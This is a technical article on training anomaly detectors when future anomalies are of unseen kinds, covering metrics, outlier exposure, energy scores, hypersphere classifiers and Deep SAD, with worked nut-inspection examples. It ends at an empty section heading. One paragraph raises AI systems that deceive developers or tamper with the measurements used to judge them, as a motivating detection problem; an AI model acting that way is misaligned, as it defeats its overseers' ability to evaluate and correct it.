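# Training anomaly detectors on known anomalies when future anomalies are of unknown kinds

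## Known anomalies, unseen anomalies and how detection is measured

Anomaly detection is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with finding observations unlike most of the data, such as a fraudulent card payment, a lesion in a medical scan or a cracked casting on a production line. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Most detectors train on normal examples alone, because anomalies are rare and costly to collect. Often, though, a few anomalies are available, and whoever builds the detector has to decide whether to use them when the next anomaly may be of a kind nobody has recorded.

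Suppose a factory that makes metal nuts has thousands of pictures of good nuts and ten of scratched ones. Its engineers want a detector that catches scratches as well as faults nobody there has thought of, which might include a thread cut the wrong way. Training on the ten pictures of scratched nuts might help the detector separate damaged metal from sound metal in general, but it might also make the detector rely on thin bright lines and miss a bad thread on a nut with a clean surface.

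Real plants face this choice because defective samples accumulate during production, but detectors trained on them struggle with defects that were not in the training data, as Krassnig and Gruber (2025) point out in *ISP-AD*, which presents a dataset from a screen-printing line. In their experiments, though, adding even a small number of real defects to synthetic ones improved detection of defects with new characteristics. Their data include 312,674 fault-free image patches and 711 with real defects.

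Normal data are the examples that a detector should accept, here the good nuts. Many papers call them in-distribution data. A known anomaly belongs to a kind that was present in training, as the scratches were. An unseen anomaly type is a kind with no example in training, and it is what the detector is really meant to find. Auxiliary outliers are data unlike the normal data, such as photographs of dogs and kitchens, that researchers collect or generate for training without claiming that they match future anomalies.

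Unseen types are hard to plan for because anomalies are less constrained than normal data. Ruff and colleagues describe normal data as a probability distribution and anomalies as the points where its density falls below some level. Researchers usually assume that normal data crowd into a limited region, but anomalies can lie anywhere outside it. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023), a survey of anomaly detection in images and video, describes two inspection datasets that show how varied anomalies can be. MVTec AD has 73 types of anomaly in 5,354 images. MVTec LOCO separates structural anomalies, such as scratches and dents, from logical ones, such as a missing or misplaced part. A photograph of a tray with one screw missing may show no damaged surface, so a detector trained on dents has little to detect. Anomalies also range from near ones that closely resemble normal data, such as a faint scar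 on a nut, to far ones that plainly differ, such as a glove left on the belt.

### Three ways to train a detector

A one-class method trains only on normal data. It fits a description of the good nuts and flags whatever departs from it. Because it sees no scratches in training, it cannot become biased towards them, but its training data also doesn't show which departures matter. Ding, Pang and Shen (2022) argue in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* that one-class methods therefore have trouble with anomalies that differ only subtly from normal data.

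Adding the ten scratched nuts gives a different regime, normal data plus a few labelled real anomalies. The remaining option is to add a very large set of auxiliary outliers. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) did this with web images, training classifiers to make low-confidence predictions on the outliers in the hope that the effect would carry over to other kinds. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes outlier exposure and training with a few labelled anomalies as very similar ideas that developed in separate fields. The algorithms are very similar, but the data differ. Ten scratched nuts are real faults of a single kind, while a million web images cover many kinds but may not include one real fault, and it is not obvious which better prepares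 a detector for a bad thread.

The usual objection to training an ordinary two-class classifier on good and bad examples, given in RBC Borealis' tutorial *Out-of-distribution II*, is that it works poorly in practice because the example outliers do not span the space of possible ones. Ruff and colleagues note that if they did, the task would be plain classification rather than anomaly detection in the strict sense.

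Papers name these training regimes inconsistently. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, use "semi-supervised" for training on normal data only and "supervised" for training on normal data plus some labelled anomalies. Ruff and colleagues treat the normal-only case as in effect "unsupervised", reserve "semi-supervised" for training that includes some labelled examples, and call the other usage confusing. They therefore call their own detector, Deep SAD, semi-supervised, while Ye and colleagues call it supervised. It is safer to classify methods by their training data: normal data only (one-class methods), normal data with known anomalies, or normal data with auxiliary outliers (outlier exposure).

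Open-set recognition is a related task in which the normal data have class labels. A system trains on a set of known classes, say five models of nut, and must then sort new inputs into those five and reject anything that belongs to none of them. Salehi and colleagues treat one-class detection as the extreme case of open-set recognition, with a single known class.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

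A detector gives each input an anomaly score and flags the input if its score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs above the threshold, and recall is the share of anomalies above it. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a single pair of rates depends on the choice of threshold as well as on the detector.

Researchers therefore report summary measures, and Hendrycks and colleagues set out the three in common use:

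- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. Guessing gives 50%.
- FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies. Lower is better.
- AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision (the share of alarms that are real) over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC and FPR95, it depends on how common anomalies are.

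Suppose the camera inspects 1,000 good nuts and 20 faulty ones. Ten of the faulty nuts have scratches, the known type, and score above every good nut. The other ten have a bad thread, which was absent from training. Nine of these score below 100 good nuts and above the other 900, and the tenth scores below 300 good nuts. There are 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 pairs of one faulty nut and one good nut. The faulty nut has the lower score in 9 × 100 + 300 = 1,200 of them, so AUROC is 18,800 / 20,000, or 94%.

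To catch 19 of the 20 faults, this seemingly good detector needs a threshold low enough to flag 100 good nuts as well, so FPR95 is 10% and 100 of the 119 alarms are false. Catching the twentieth fault adds another 200 false alarms. AUPR is about 56%, compared with about 2% for guessing. A rate of 20 faults in 1,020 nuts is also very high for a production line. If one nut in 1,000 were faulty, with the same mix of faults, AUROC and FPR95 would stay the same, but the threshold that catches 95% of faults would produce roughly 105 false alarms for every real one.

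The 94% is pooled over both types of anomaly, so it also hides how much worse the detector does on the unseen type. Computed separately, AUROC is 100% on the scratched nuts, which are the known type, and 88% on the bad threads, which are the unseen type.

Such gaps appear in published results. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied outlier exposure to a classifier for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, average AUROC was 87.9%, AUPR was 58.2% and FPR95 was 38.5%. Their tests had one anomaly for every five normal images, a far higher proportion than a factory or a bank would see. Krassnig and Gruber write that scores on MVTec AD already exceed 99% AUROC, and that benchmarks with clean laboratory images lead people to overestimate how well detectors will work in factories.

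Setting the threshold for FPR95, so that it catches 95% of the anomalies, requires examples of those anomalies. They are available in an evaluation, but not in use if the type is unseen. Ye and colleagues describe a procedure that works without them: choose a tolerable false positive rate, score a validation set of normal data, and set the threshold so that only that share of the normal scores lies above it. The plant's operators then know roughly how many false alarms to expect, but not what share of the bad threads the detector will catch.

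### Testing on types kept out of training

A held-out-type test estimates that recall by keeping whole kinds of anomaly out of training and tuning. Holding out individual images is not enough, because if scratched nuts are in both the training and test sets, the test measures how well the detector recognises scratches.

Ding and colleagues ran both designs in 2022. In their "general setting", the known anomalies are a random draw from all kinds in the dataset. In their "hard setting", the known anomalies all come from one kind, and the test anomalies come only from the other kinds. The choice of setting can change whether training on known anomalies appears worthwhile. The researchers compared DevNet, which trains with known anomalies, with KDAD, which trains on normal images only. The images came from Mars rovers, and the anomalies were geologically interesting finds. With ten known anomalies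 in the general setting, DevNet had an AUROC of 79.0% and KDAD had 64.2%. In the hard setting, averaged over the choice of known kind, DevNet fell to 58.8% and KDAD had 64.4%.

The hard setting includes a problem much like the nut camera's. With ten scratched metal nuts as the known anomalies, and bent, discoloured and flipped nuts in the test, DevNet scored 99.1% and KDAD 73.7%, so scratches can help a great deal. With ten colour-stained carpets as the known anomalies, and cuts, holes and other faults in the test, DevNet scored slightly below KDAD (76.7% against 78.7%). SAOE, a detector that adds synthetic anomalies and outlier exposure, scored 46.7% on the same test, which is worse than guessing. KDAD uses a different network from the others, which may explain some of the gap.

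*Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to three-dimensional scans of washers, pins, screws and nuts with five types of real defect (convex, concave, scratch, scar and deformation). It split the defect types into seen and unseen groups with no overlap. When the number of labelled anomalies of the known types rose from five to ten, the paper's own method did not get better at telling faulty objects from good ones, with an average AUROC of 84.4% with five and 82.7% with ten. It did get better at locating the defective points, from 70.5% to 76.3%.

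The difficulty of such a test depends on how the anomaly types are defined. Scars and scratches have different labels, but Liang and colleagues describe both as highly localised marks, so a detector trained on one has to generalise only a little to detect the other. It has to generalise further to detect a deformed part, and further still to detect a missing one. A score on "unseen types" therefore means little unless the reader knows which types were in training.

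Tuning can bias the test even when the training set is clean. Suppose the engineers train fifty versions of their detector on good and scratched nuts, try all fifty on nuts with bad threads, and keep the best. Although the training set contained no bad threads, the engineers used them to choose the detector, so its score on them is inflated and they no longer count as an unseen type. This practice was common in early work. ODIN, a detector from 2018, has two settings that scale a classifier's confidence and slightly change its input, and RBC Borealis lists the need for example outliers to choose these settings as a drawback. Hendrycks and colleagues note that ODIN's developers tuned the settings for each source of anomalies, and they decline to compare their own results directly with such work. They chose the weight on their outlier term using separate validation outliers, and removed anything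 from their auxiliary images that overlapped with the test outliers.

### Four views of what known anomalies are good for

Researchers disagree about how to use the examples they have. Some hold that a detector trained on enough varied outliers will also flag kinds that were not among them. Others would mainly model normal data and use known anomalies only to make small corrections to that model. A third group starts from classifiers and holds that a network that separates the known classes well already provides most of what is needed to reject an unknown one. Others doubt that any sample of anomalies, however large, can represent all the rest.

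In AI safety, the disagreement matters for cases where nobody has a real example to learn from. Developers would like to detect when an AI system deceives them or tampers with the measurements they use to judge it, but the mechanism they most need to catch may be one that no system has yet shown. They can collect behaviour they trust and stage imitations of tampering and lying, but they don't know whether a detector trained on the imitations would catch the real thing. The engineers using the nut camera face the same question, but they can wait for a bad thread to turn up and then check.

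## The case for training on many varied outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the problem that normal data is hard to describe completely. A model that gave the exact probability of every possible photograph of a good nut could flag anything improbable, but nobody knows how to build one for complex images or text. They propose instead to train a network to separate normal data from a large, mixed collection of outliers. The network should learn to rely on general signs that an input is out of place, and kinds of outlier absent from training should show some of the same signs. In their words, the network acquires "a more conservative concept of the inliers".

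The claim is that what a network learns from varied outliers transfers to faults it hasn't seen, so the collection doesn't have to contain the faults that matter. Training on web photographs only has to make the network sensitive to features that distinguish good nuts from dogs and kitchens, and that also happen to distinguish them from nuts with bad threads.

### The training objective

Outlier exposure adds one term to whatever loss the model already has:

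$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{out}}\big[L_{OE}(f(x'),f(x),y)\big]\Big]$$

Here f is the model, x is a normal example with label y, and L is the ordinary loss, such as the penalty for putting a nut in the wrong class. The auxiliary outlier is x′, L_OE is the penalty for treating it as familiar, and λ is the weight on that penalty. If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. If the data have no labels, the loss does not use y.

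The form of L_OE depends on the model. A classifier with k classes produces k raw outputs, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. The simplest detector takes the highest of these probabilities as the classifier's confidence and uses its negative as the anomaly score. For this case the outlier penalty is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U, which gives every class the same probability, and the classifier's output:

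$$H(U;f(x'))=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x')$$

Suppose a classifier sorts nuts into hexagonal, square and wing nuts, and gives a photograph of a dog probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. The dog's anomaly score is −0.90, much like that of a good hexagonal nut, so the detector accepts it as normal. The penalty is −(ln 0.90 + ln 0.08 + ln 0.02)/3, or about 2.18. Its slope with respect to each logit is the probability of the class minus one third, or +0.57, −0.25 and −0.31. Training therefore lowers the logit for hexagonal nuts and raises the other two. A step of size 1 on the logits would change the probabilities to about 80%, 16% and 4%, and reduce the penalty to 1.74. The penalty reaches its minimum of 1.10 when all three probabilities are one third, which gives the dog an anomaly score of −0.33. On real nuts, the ordinary loss still rewards a high probability for the correct class, which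 keeps their scores near −1.

This training flattens the whole set of predicted probabilities, so an anomaly score that uses all of them works better than one that uses only the highest. Hendrycks and colleagues found that scoring inputs by how close the full output was to uniform cut FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 38.5% to 33.3%.

A density model needs a different penalty because it has no classes. It assigns each image a likelihood, and an image with a low likelihood counts as anomalous. The penalty compares a normal image with an outlier:

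$$\max\{0,\; n+\mathrm{nll}(x)-\mathrm{nll}(x')\}$$

The term nll is the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less likely images, and n is the number of pixels, which is 1,024 for a 32 × 32 image. If a normal image has an nll of 3,000 and an outlier has an nll of 2,500, the model assigns the outlier a higher likelihood, and the penalty is 1,024 + 3,000 − 2,500 = 1,524. The penalty falls to zero once the outlier's nll is at least 1,024 above the normal image's. This version requires only a large enough gap between the two and sets no target for the outlier's likelihood itself.

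### The original experiments

The image experiments used five classifiers. Three sorted small pictures from SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes). Their outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures. The other two sorted larger pictures from Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of object) and Places365 (365 kinds of scene). Their outliers came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. The researchers fine-tuned each trained classifier for a few passes with the extra penalty.

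They then tested each classifier on eight or nine sources of anomalies, including random noise, textures, scenes and icons, without tuning anything to those sources. They set λ using validation outliers that were mostly damaged versions of normal images, such as pictures cut into 16 patches that were then shuffled. The table gives averages over the test sources for the confidence-based detector.

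| Normal data | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The clearest evidence of transfer comes from the house-number classifier, although it was already a good detector. Training it with natural photographs as outliers reduced false alarms at the 95% threshold from 11.4% to 0.3% when the anomalies were icons and emojis, and from 6.4% to 0.1% when they were photographed letters. Emojis look nothing like natural scenes, so the network can't have been matching test images to similar outliers from training.

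The averages overstate how well the method would work in a factory. Three of the eight test sources for each CIFAR classifier are random noise or computer-drawn blobs, which are far anomalies. When the anomalies were CIFAR-10 photographs, which closely resemble the normal data, the CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved, with FPR95 going from 64.9% to 62.1% and AUROC from 75.4% to 75.7%. When the Places365 classifier was tested on 69 kinds of scene that were not among its classes, its FPR95 went from 87.3% to 87.5%. A CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100 improved more, with FPR95 falling from 43.5% to 28.0%, so the method can help with near anomalies, but much less dependably.

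Some of the test anomalies may also not have been new in kind. Hendrycks and colleagues removed overlapping images, but a collection scraped from the web almost certainly still includes other bedrooms, streets and textured surfaces. For those sources, the experiment held out datasets but perhaps not kinds of anomaly, which makes the emojis more convincing evidence.

For text, the researchers used Wikipedia sentences as outliers and measured the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 90% of anomalies, which included emails, restaurant reviews and image captions. The rate fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for a classifier of newsgroup posts, from 43.5% to 0.8% for a classifier of questions, and from 74.9% to 27.3% for a classifier of film reviews. Among language models, exposure cut the rate from 48.5% to about 1% for a model that predicted words, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for one that predicted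 characters, which would leave that detector useless in practice.

The density model's results are a reason not to rely on normal data alone. PixelCNN++, a network that estimates the likelihood of an image pixel by pixel, was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, but it assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs it had trained on. With house numbers as anomalies, its AUROC was 15.8%, far worse than guessing. Outlier exposure raised this to 75.8%, and raised the average over eight anomaly sources from 65.8% to 83.7%. The model still wasn't usable at a strict threshold, since catching 95% of the house numbers meant flagging 86.9% of the normal photographs.

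### Which outliers helped

How well the training generalised depended on the choice of outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to normal images, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. Images from a generator network also worked less well than web photographs.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. With ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, a CIFAR-10 classifier had an average AUPR of 78.5%. Thirty classes raised this to 85.1% and fifty to 85.3%, after which more classes added almost nothing. The main experiment had 59.2% with no outliers and 90.5% with web images, so even ten classes supplied a large part of the gain. Training on only 50,000 web images worked almost as well as training on the full set. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images, but in only ten classes, and it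 hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier when used as the outlier set.

Training on many outlier classes does not guarantee a strong detector on larger images either. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as normal data and 800 others as outliers, and plain outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 85.8%. The paper's own variant reduced FPR95 from 69.2% to 63.6%, but it also lowered AUROC to 80.8%.

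A network can also learn to separate outliers from normal data using differences that have nothing to do with the anomalies it needs to detect. In their text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues had to clean the Wikipedia sentences so that they looked more like the normal text. Without this step, the network could lower its loss by using what they call "easy-to-learn cues", and the resulting detector was weaker. The same could happen at the nut factory, where good nuts all appear on the same grey belt and web photographs never do. A network could separate the two perfectly by checking for the belt, but it would then accept every nut with a bad thread, since those appear on the belt too. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a similar problem, that detectors trained with auxiliary data tend to overfit differences in appearance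 between datasets rather than differences in what the images show.

Making the outliers harder only partly solves the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to outliers that were difficult for the network. This improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of noise and other anomalies without plausible local detail. Hard examples evidently can't fully replace easy ones, which is a reason to keep both.

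Studies disagree about how much training on outliers reduces the classifier's accuracy at its main job. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that accuracy would barely change, and fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-10 error rate only from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start did better than fine-tuning on both accuracy and detection, with an error rate of 4.26% and an FPR95 of 6.15%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that exposure improved detection on most benchmarks where the anomalies were new kinds of object, but not on handwritten digits. It also found that exposure significantly reduced accuracy on normal data and on altered versions of it. The paper attributes this to the loss, which trains the network to be uncertain over a very large set of inputs that may include familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. Such a network might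 reject a good nut under a new lamp.

### Using energy instead of confidence

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, kept the auxiliary outliers but changed the quantity that training pushes up or down. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logits (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) give exactly the same probabilities, even though the network responded much more strongly to the first input. Energy retains that difference. In its simplest form it is

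$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{f_i(x)}$$

where f_i(x) now stands for the logit of class i rather than its probability. The two sets of logits have energies of about −10 and −5, and higher energy means more anomalous. In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had almost identical softmax confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

Energy works as a score on an existing classifier without any outliers. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned classifiers with a penalty that widens the gap. For a normal example x and an outlier x′, with averages taken over each set, the penalty is

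$$\big(\max(0,E(x)-m_{in})\big)^2+\big(\max(0,m_{out}-E(x'))\big)^2$$

The two margins, m_in and m_out, set an upper limit on the energy of normal data and a lower limit on the energy of outliers. With margins of −20 and −5, a normal image with energy −12 incurs a penalty of 8² = 64, and an outlier with energy −9 incurs a penalty of 4² = 16. Normal images below −20 and outliers above −5 incur no penalty, so training doesn't push their energies further.

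Liu and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of anomalies that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal data. This reverses the definition used in the table above, so the figures are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, averaged over six anomaly datasets, their FPR95 without outliers was 51.0% for softmax confidence and 33.0% for energy. Training with tiny web images as outliers lowered it to 8.5% with the original outlier exposure loss and 3.3% with the energy loss. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from the outliers, and a smaller part came from the change of loss.

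CIFAR-100 was harder, with 58.1% for outlier exposure and 47.6% for the energy version. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the known classes, had 54.0%. This was better than the original form of outlier exposure and required no fine-tuning on web images, although the detector's AUROC was slightly lower. Fine-tuning with the energy loss also helped detect anomalies that resembled the normal data. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as anomalies, it raised AUROC from 87% for the energy score alone to 94%.

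### Hypersphere and binary classifiers

The methods so far add outliers to the training of a model that already has another task, such as classifying objects. If there is only one normal class, the obvious approach is to train a binary classifier to separate normal data from outliers. The usual objection is that no set of outliers covers every kind of anomaly. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2021) and *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) tested this objection by comparing an ordinary binary classifier with one whose region for normal data is bounded on all sides.

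Both detectors use a network to map an image x to a point z, then convert z into a probability l(z) that the image is normal. They minimise cross-entropy, which is −log l(z) for a normal image and −log(1 − l(z)) for an outlier. The binary classifier separates the points with a flat boundary and treats everything on one side as normal. That side has no outer limit, so an anomaly far from all training data can still fall within it.

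The hypersphere classifier instead sets l(z) = exp(−‖z‖²), where ‖z‖ is the distance of the point from the origin. The probability of being normal is 1 at the origin and falls in every direction. Substituting this into the cross-entropy gives the hypersphere loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\|z_i\|^2-(1-y_i)\log\big(1-e^{-\|z_i\|^2}\big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over n training images, with y equal to 1 for normal images and 0 for outliers. A normal image at a squared distance of 0.1 from the origin has a loss of 0.1, and one at 3 has a loss of 3. An outlier at 0.1 has a loss of 2.35, and one at 3 has a loss of 0.05. Training therefore moves normal images toward the origin and outliers away from it, and the squared distance serves as the anomaly score. Without outliers, only the first term remains, which is the loss of a one-class method called Deep SVDD. The researchers got the best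 results by replacing the squared distance with √(‖z‖² + 1) − 1, which grows more slowly for distant points.

*AP-OOD* (2026) applies a version of the same idea to text. It trains a detector with a loss of this exponential form, using a distance between text representations, and stresses that a detector should adapt to however many auxiliary examples are available.

### How few outliers can suffice

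In their main tests, Liznerski and colleagues treated one class, such as airplanes, as normal and all the other classes in the dataset as anomalies. They trained only on the normal class and outliers from outside the dataset, repeated this for each class, and averaged the results. With the full outlier sets, the hypersphere classifier's closed region gave no advantage on natural photographs. The binary classifier reached an AUROC of 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on 30 ImageNet classes, compared with 95.9% and 97.3% for the hypersphere classifier. CSI, the strongest method in their comparison that used no outliers, reached 94.3% and 91.6%.

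Very small outlier sets were enough to compete with earlier methods. Ruff and colleagues found that a binary classifier with 64 random outlier images beat the previous best score on the ImageNet test, 85.7%. By 2022 CSI had reached 91.6%, and the classifier needed about 256 images to beat that. Both image sets are tiny next to the collections that Hendrycks and colleagues started from.

Even a single class of outlier could work. In Ruff and colleagues' experiments, a network trained to separate automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting things that are not automobiles, although the test contained no beavers. Performance still rose with more classes, in line with the earlier findings on variety. But the good performance with only one class is hard to reconcile with the idea that training outliers must cover the range of anomalies.

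Ruff and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a natural photograph contains structure at many scales, from overall colour to fine texture, so a single image may offer many examples of how something can differ from normal data. They tested this by blurring the 64 ImageNet outliers, which removes fine detail first. AUROC dropped quickly with even a little blur, and the same happened on CIFAR-10. The result supports the explanation, but blurring also makes the outliers easy to recognise by their blur alone, and a network that relied on that cue would also perform worse.

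With only a handful of outlier images, the hypersphere classifier did better than the binary classifier. The binary classifier overtook it at about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet and on a dataset of bird species. Liznerski and colleagues then searched for the best and worst single outlier image. With the best one, the hypersphere classifier reached 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes, and the binary classifier reached 69.9% and 75.5%. However, they judged each candidate by its results on the test anomalies, so an engineer could not identify the best image in advance.

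The worst images matter more to somebody who can't choose their examples, such as a plant with one photograph of one fault. In a version of the ImageNet test with fine detail filtered out of every picture, training on the worst single outlier gave an AUROC of 44.6% for the hypersphere classifier and 26.1% for the binary classifier. Both are worse than guessing, but the binary classifier's score is much lower, so the plant would have good reason to prefer the hypersphere classifier.

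The hypersphere classifier also did better on simple images. On handwritten digits and small greyscale pictures of clothing, it did well with a single outlier, while the binary classifier needed many. Blurring made little difference on the digits, where the hypersphere classifier stayed ahead throughout. The old objection to binary classifiers holds for these pictures, which have little structure at different scales.

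Both detectors needed more outliers when the normal data was more varied. Liznerski and colleagues reversed the test by treating nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the tenth as anomalous. With the full outlier set, the binary classifier's AUROC was 86.6%, about ten points lower than with one normal class, and the hypersphere classifier's was 84.8%.

A network with broad enough pretraining may not need outliers to detect anomalies in natural images. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, can compare a picture with the phrases "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of something". With no outliers and no training images from the test datasets, this method scored 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet. Fine-tuning with outliers raised the CIFAR-10 score to 99.6% and left the ImageNet score almost unchanged. Liznerski and colleagues caution that CLIP's pretraining may have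 included the classes that later serve as anomalies, though they cite evidence that removing overlapping images made little difference to CLIP on average. CLIP's success still seems to come from varied training data, but the variety is in the pretraining data rather than in a set of outliers.

Web photographs helped least on factory images. On MVTec AD, with all of ImageNet-22K except the ImageNet-1K classes available as outliers, the hypersphere classifier averaged 70.1% AUROC and the binary classifier averaged 66.1%. Deep SVDD, which used no outliers, averaged 64.0%, and a specialised method from 2022 scored around 99%. Changing the number of web images made almost no difference. CLIP scored 56.4% on its own and 76.2% after fine-tuning with the outliers.

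On the dataset's metal nuts, the hypersphere classifier scored 62.7% and the binary classifier 54.5%, which is barely better than guessing. In Ding and colleagues' tests, DevNet scored 99.1% on other faults in metal nuts after training on ten scratched ones. That is a very large gap for ten photographs, but the networks and test sets also differ, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of training on real faults.

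## The case for modelling normal data and using known anomalies sparingly

Security software that matches network traffic against signatures, which are recorded patterns of known attacks, misses any attack that nobody has recorded. *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues, 2013) argues that a classifier trained on old attacks has a similar weakness. The classifier learns a boundary between normal traffic and the attacks in its training set, and a new kind of attack can easily fall on the normal side.

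Methods that learn from a few labels usually assume that data form clusters, so that points close together belong to the same class. This is reasonable for good nuts, which look much alike, but not for faulty ones, since a scratched nut and a nut with a bad thread may have nothing in common except that both are faulty. If so, a detector can't learn to recognize a bad thread from any number of scratched nuts, and can only catch both faults by modelling what good nuts look like. Scratched nuts are still useful for correcting that model where it is too loose. Görnitz and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a one-class method and adding labels to it, rather than starting from a classifier.

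They illustrated the argument with artificial data containing two normal clusters and three anomaly clusters. When all three anomaly clusters were in the training data, classifier-based methods clearly beat a one-class method. When the researchers removed two from training but kept them in the test, the classifier-based methods missed the new anomalies and fell behind the one-class method, which still detected only about 40%. Their own method, SSAD, did better than both. They designed this example to make their point, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. They report that on real network traffic, SSAD was more accurate than competing methods and needed far fewer labels.

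SSAD builds on support vector data description (SVDD), which encloses most of the normal data in as small a sphere as possible. With centre c, radius R and φ(x) for the features of an input x, the anomaly score is

$$f(x)=\|\phi(x)-c\|^2-R^2$$

A positive score means the input lies outside the sphere. SSAD adds a penalty for any labelled anomaly that isn't outside by at least some margin. Suppose R² is 4 and the margin is 0.5. A scratched nut at a squared distance of 3 from the centre lies inside the sphere, and its penalty is 4 + 0.5 − 3 = 1.5. Training can reduce this penalty by shrinking the sphere or moving its centre. A scratched nut at a squared distance of 5 has no penalty and no effect on the sphere. Known anomalies therefore change the description of normal data only when they lie inside the sphere or within the margin around it.

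Görnitz and colleagues also propose a method for choosing which examples a person should label, partly to find new clusters of anomalies sooner. A plant could use this to direct an inspector to the doubtful nuts.

### Deep SVDD and Deep SAD

SVDD needs features in which normal data form a compact group. Deep SVDD, from 2018, trains a neural network φ to produce them by minimising the average squared distance from a centre:

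$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2$$

The sum runs over n training images, nearly all of them normal, and the full loss also has a standard penalty on large network weights. Training starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The compressing half becomes φ, and its average output on the training images becomes the centre c, which then stays fixed. Further training moves the outputs for these images towards c, so the network has to use whatever good nuts have in common. An image's anomaly score is the distance between its output and c.

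A network could also minimise this loss by mapping every image to c, which would make it useless as a detector. Deep SVDD prevents this by leaving out the constant terms that networks normally add at each layer and avoiding activation functions with bounded outputs.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extended the method to use m labelled examples. Apart from the same penalty on weights, the loss of their detector, Deep SAD, is

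$$\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2+\frac{\eta}{n+m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\|\phi(\tilde{x}_j)-c\|^2\right)^{\tilde{y}_j}$$

The label ỹ is +1 for an example known to be normal and −1 for a known anomaly, and η sets the weight of the labelled examples. For an anomaly, the exponent inverts the squared distance, so the penalty is large near the centre and small far from it.

Suppose 99 good nuts each lie at a squared distance of 0.1 from the centre, giving a Deep SVDD loss of 0.1. With η equal to 1, a scratched nut at a squared distance of 0.2 adds a penalty of 1/0.2 = 5. The loss rises to (9.9 + 5)/100 = 0.149, and the scratched nut accounts for about a third of it. Moving that nut to a squared distance of 2 cuts its penalty to 0.5 and the loss to 0.104. Moving it further, to 4, lowers the loss only to 0.1015.

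All the nuts pass through the same network, so pushing the scratched one outwards may also push good ones outwards. Moving the scratched nut from a squared distance of 0.2 to 2 lowers the loss only if it adds less than about 0.045 to the average squared distance of the good nuts. For a move from 2 to 4, that threshold falls to about 0.0025. Once a known anomaly is well away from the centre, training therefore depends almost entirely on the good nuts. An anomaly very close to the centre has more influence. At a squared distance of 0.001 the penalty is 1,000, so a good nut that somebody mislabels as scratched could dominate training.

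Ruff and colleagues also tried subtracting the anomaly's squared distance from the loss. The loss then had no lower limit, because the network could always push the anomaly further out, and training diverged.

"Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection" interprets its method, Deep SAD, in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Pulling normal data towards a centre gives it low entropy, while known anomalies should have high entropy, since they could come from any number of sources. But the loss only penalises known anomalies for being close to the centre, so it neither requires them to form a cluster nor prevents them from doing so.

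### How Deep SAD performed on unseen classes

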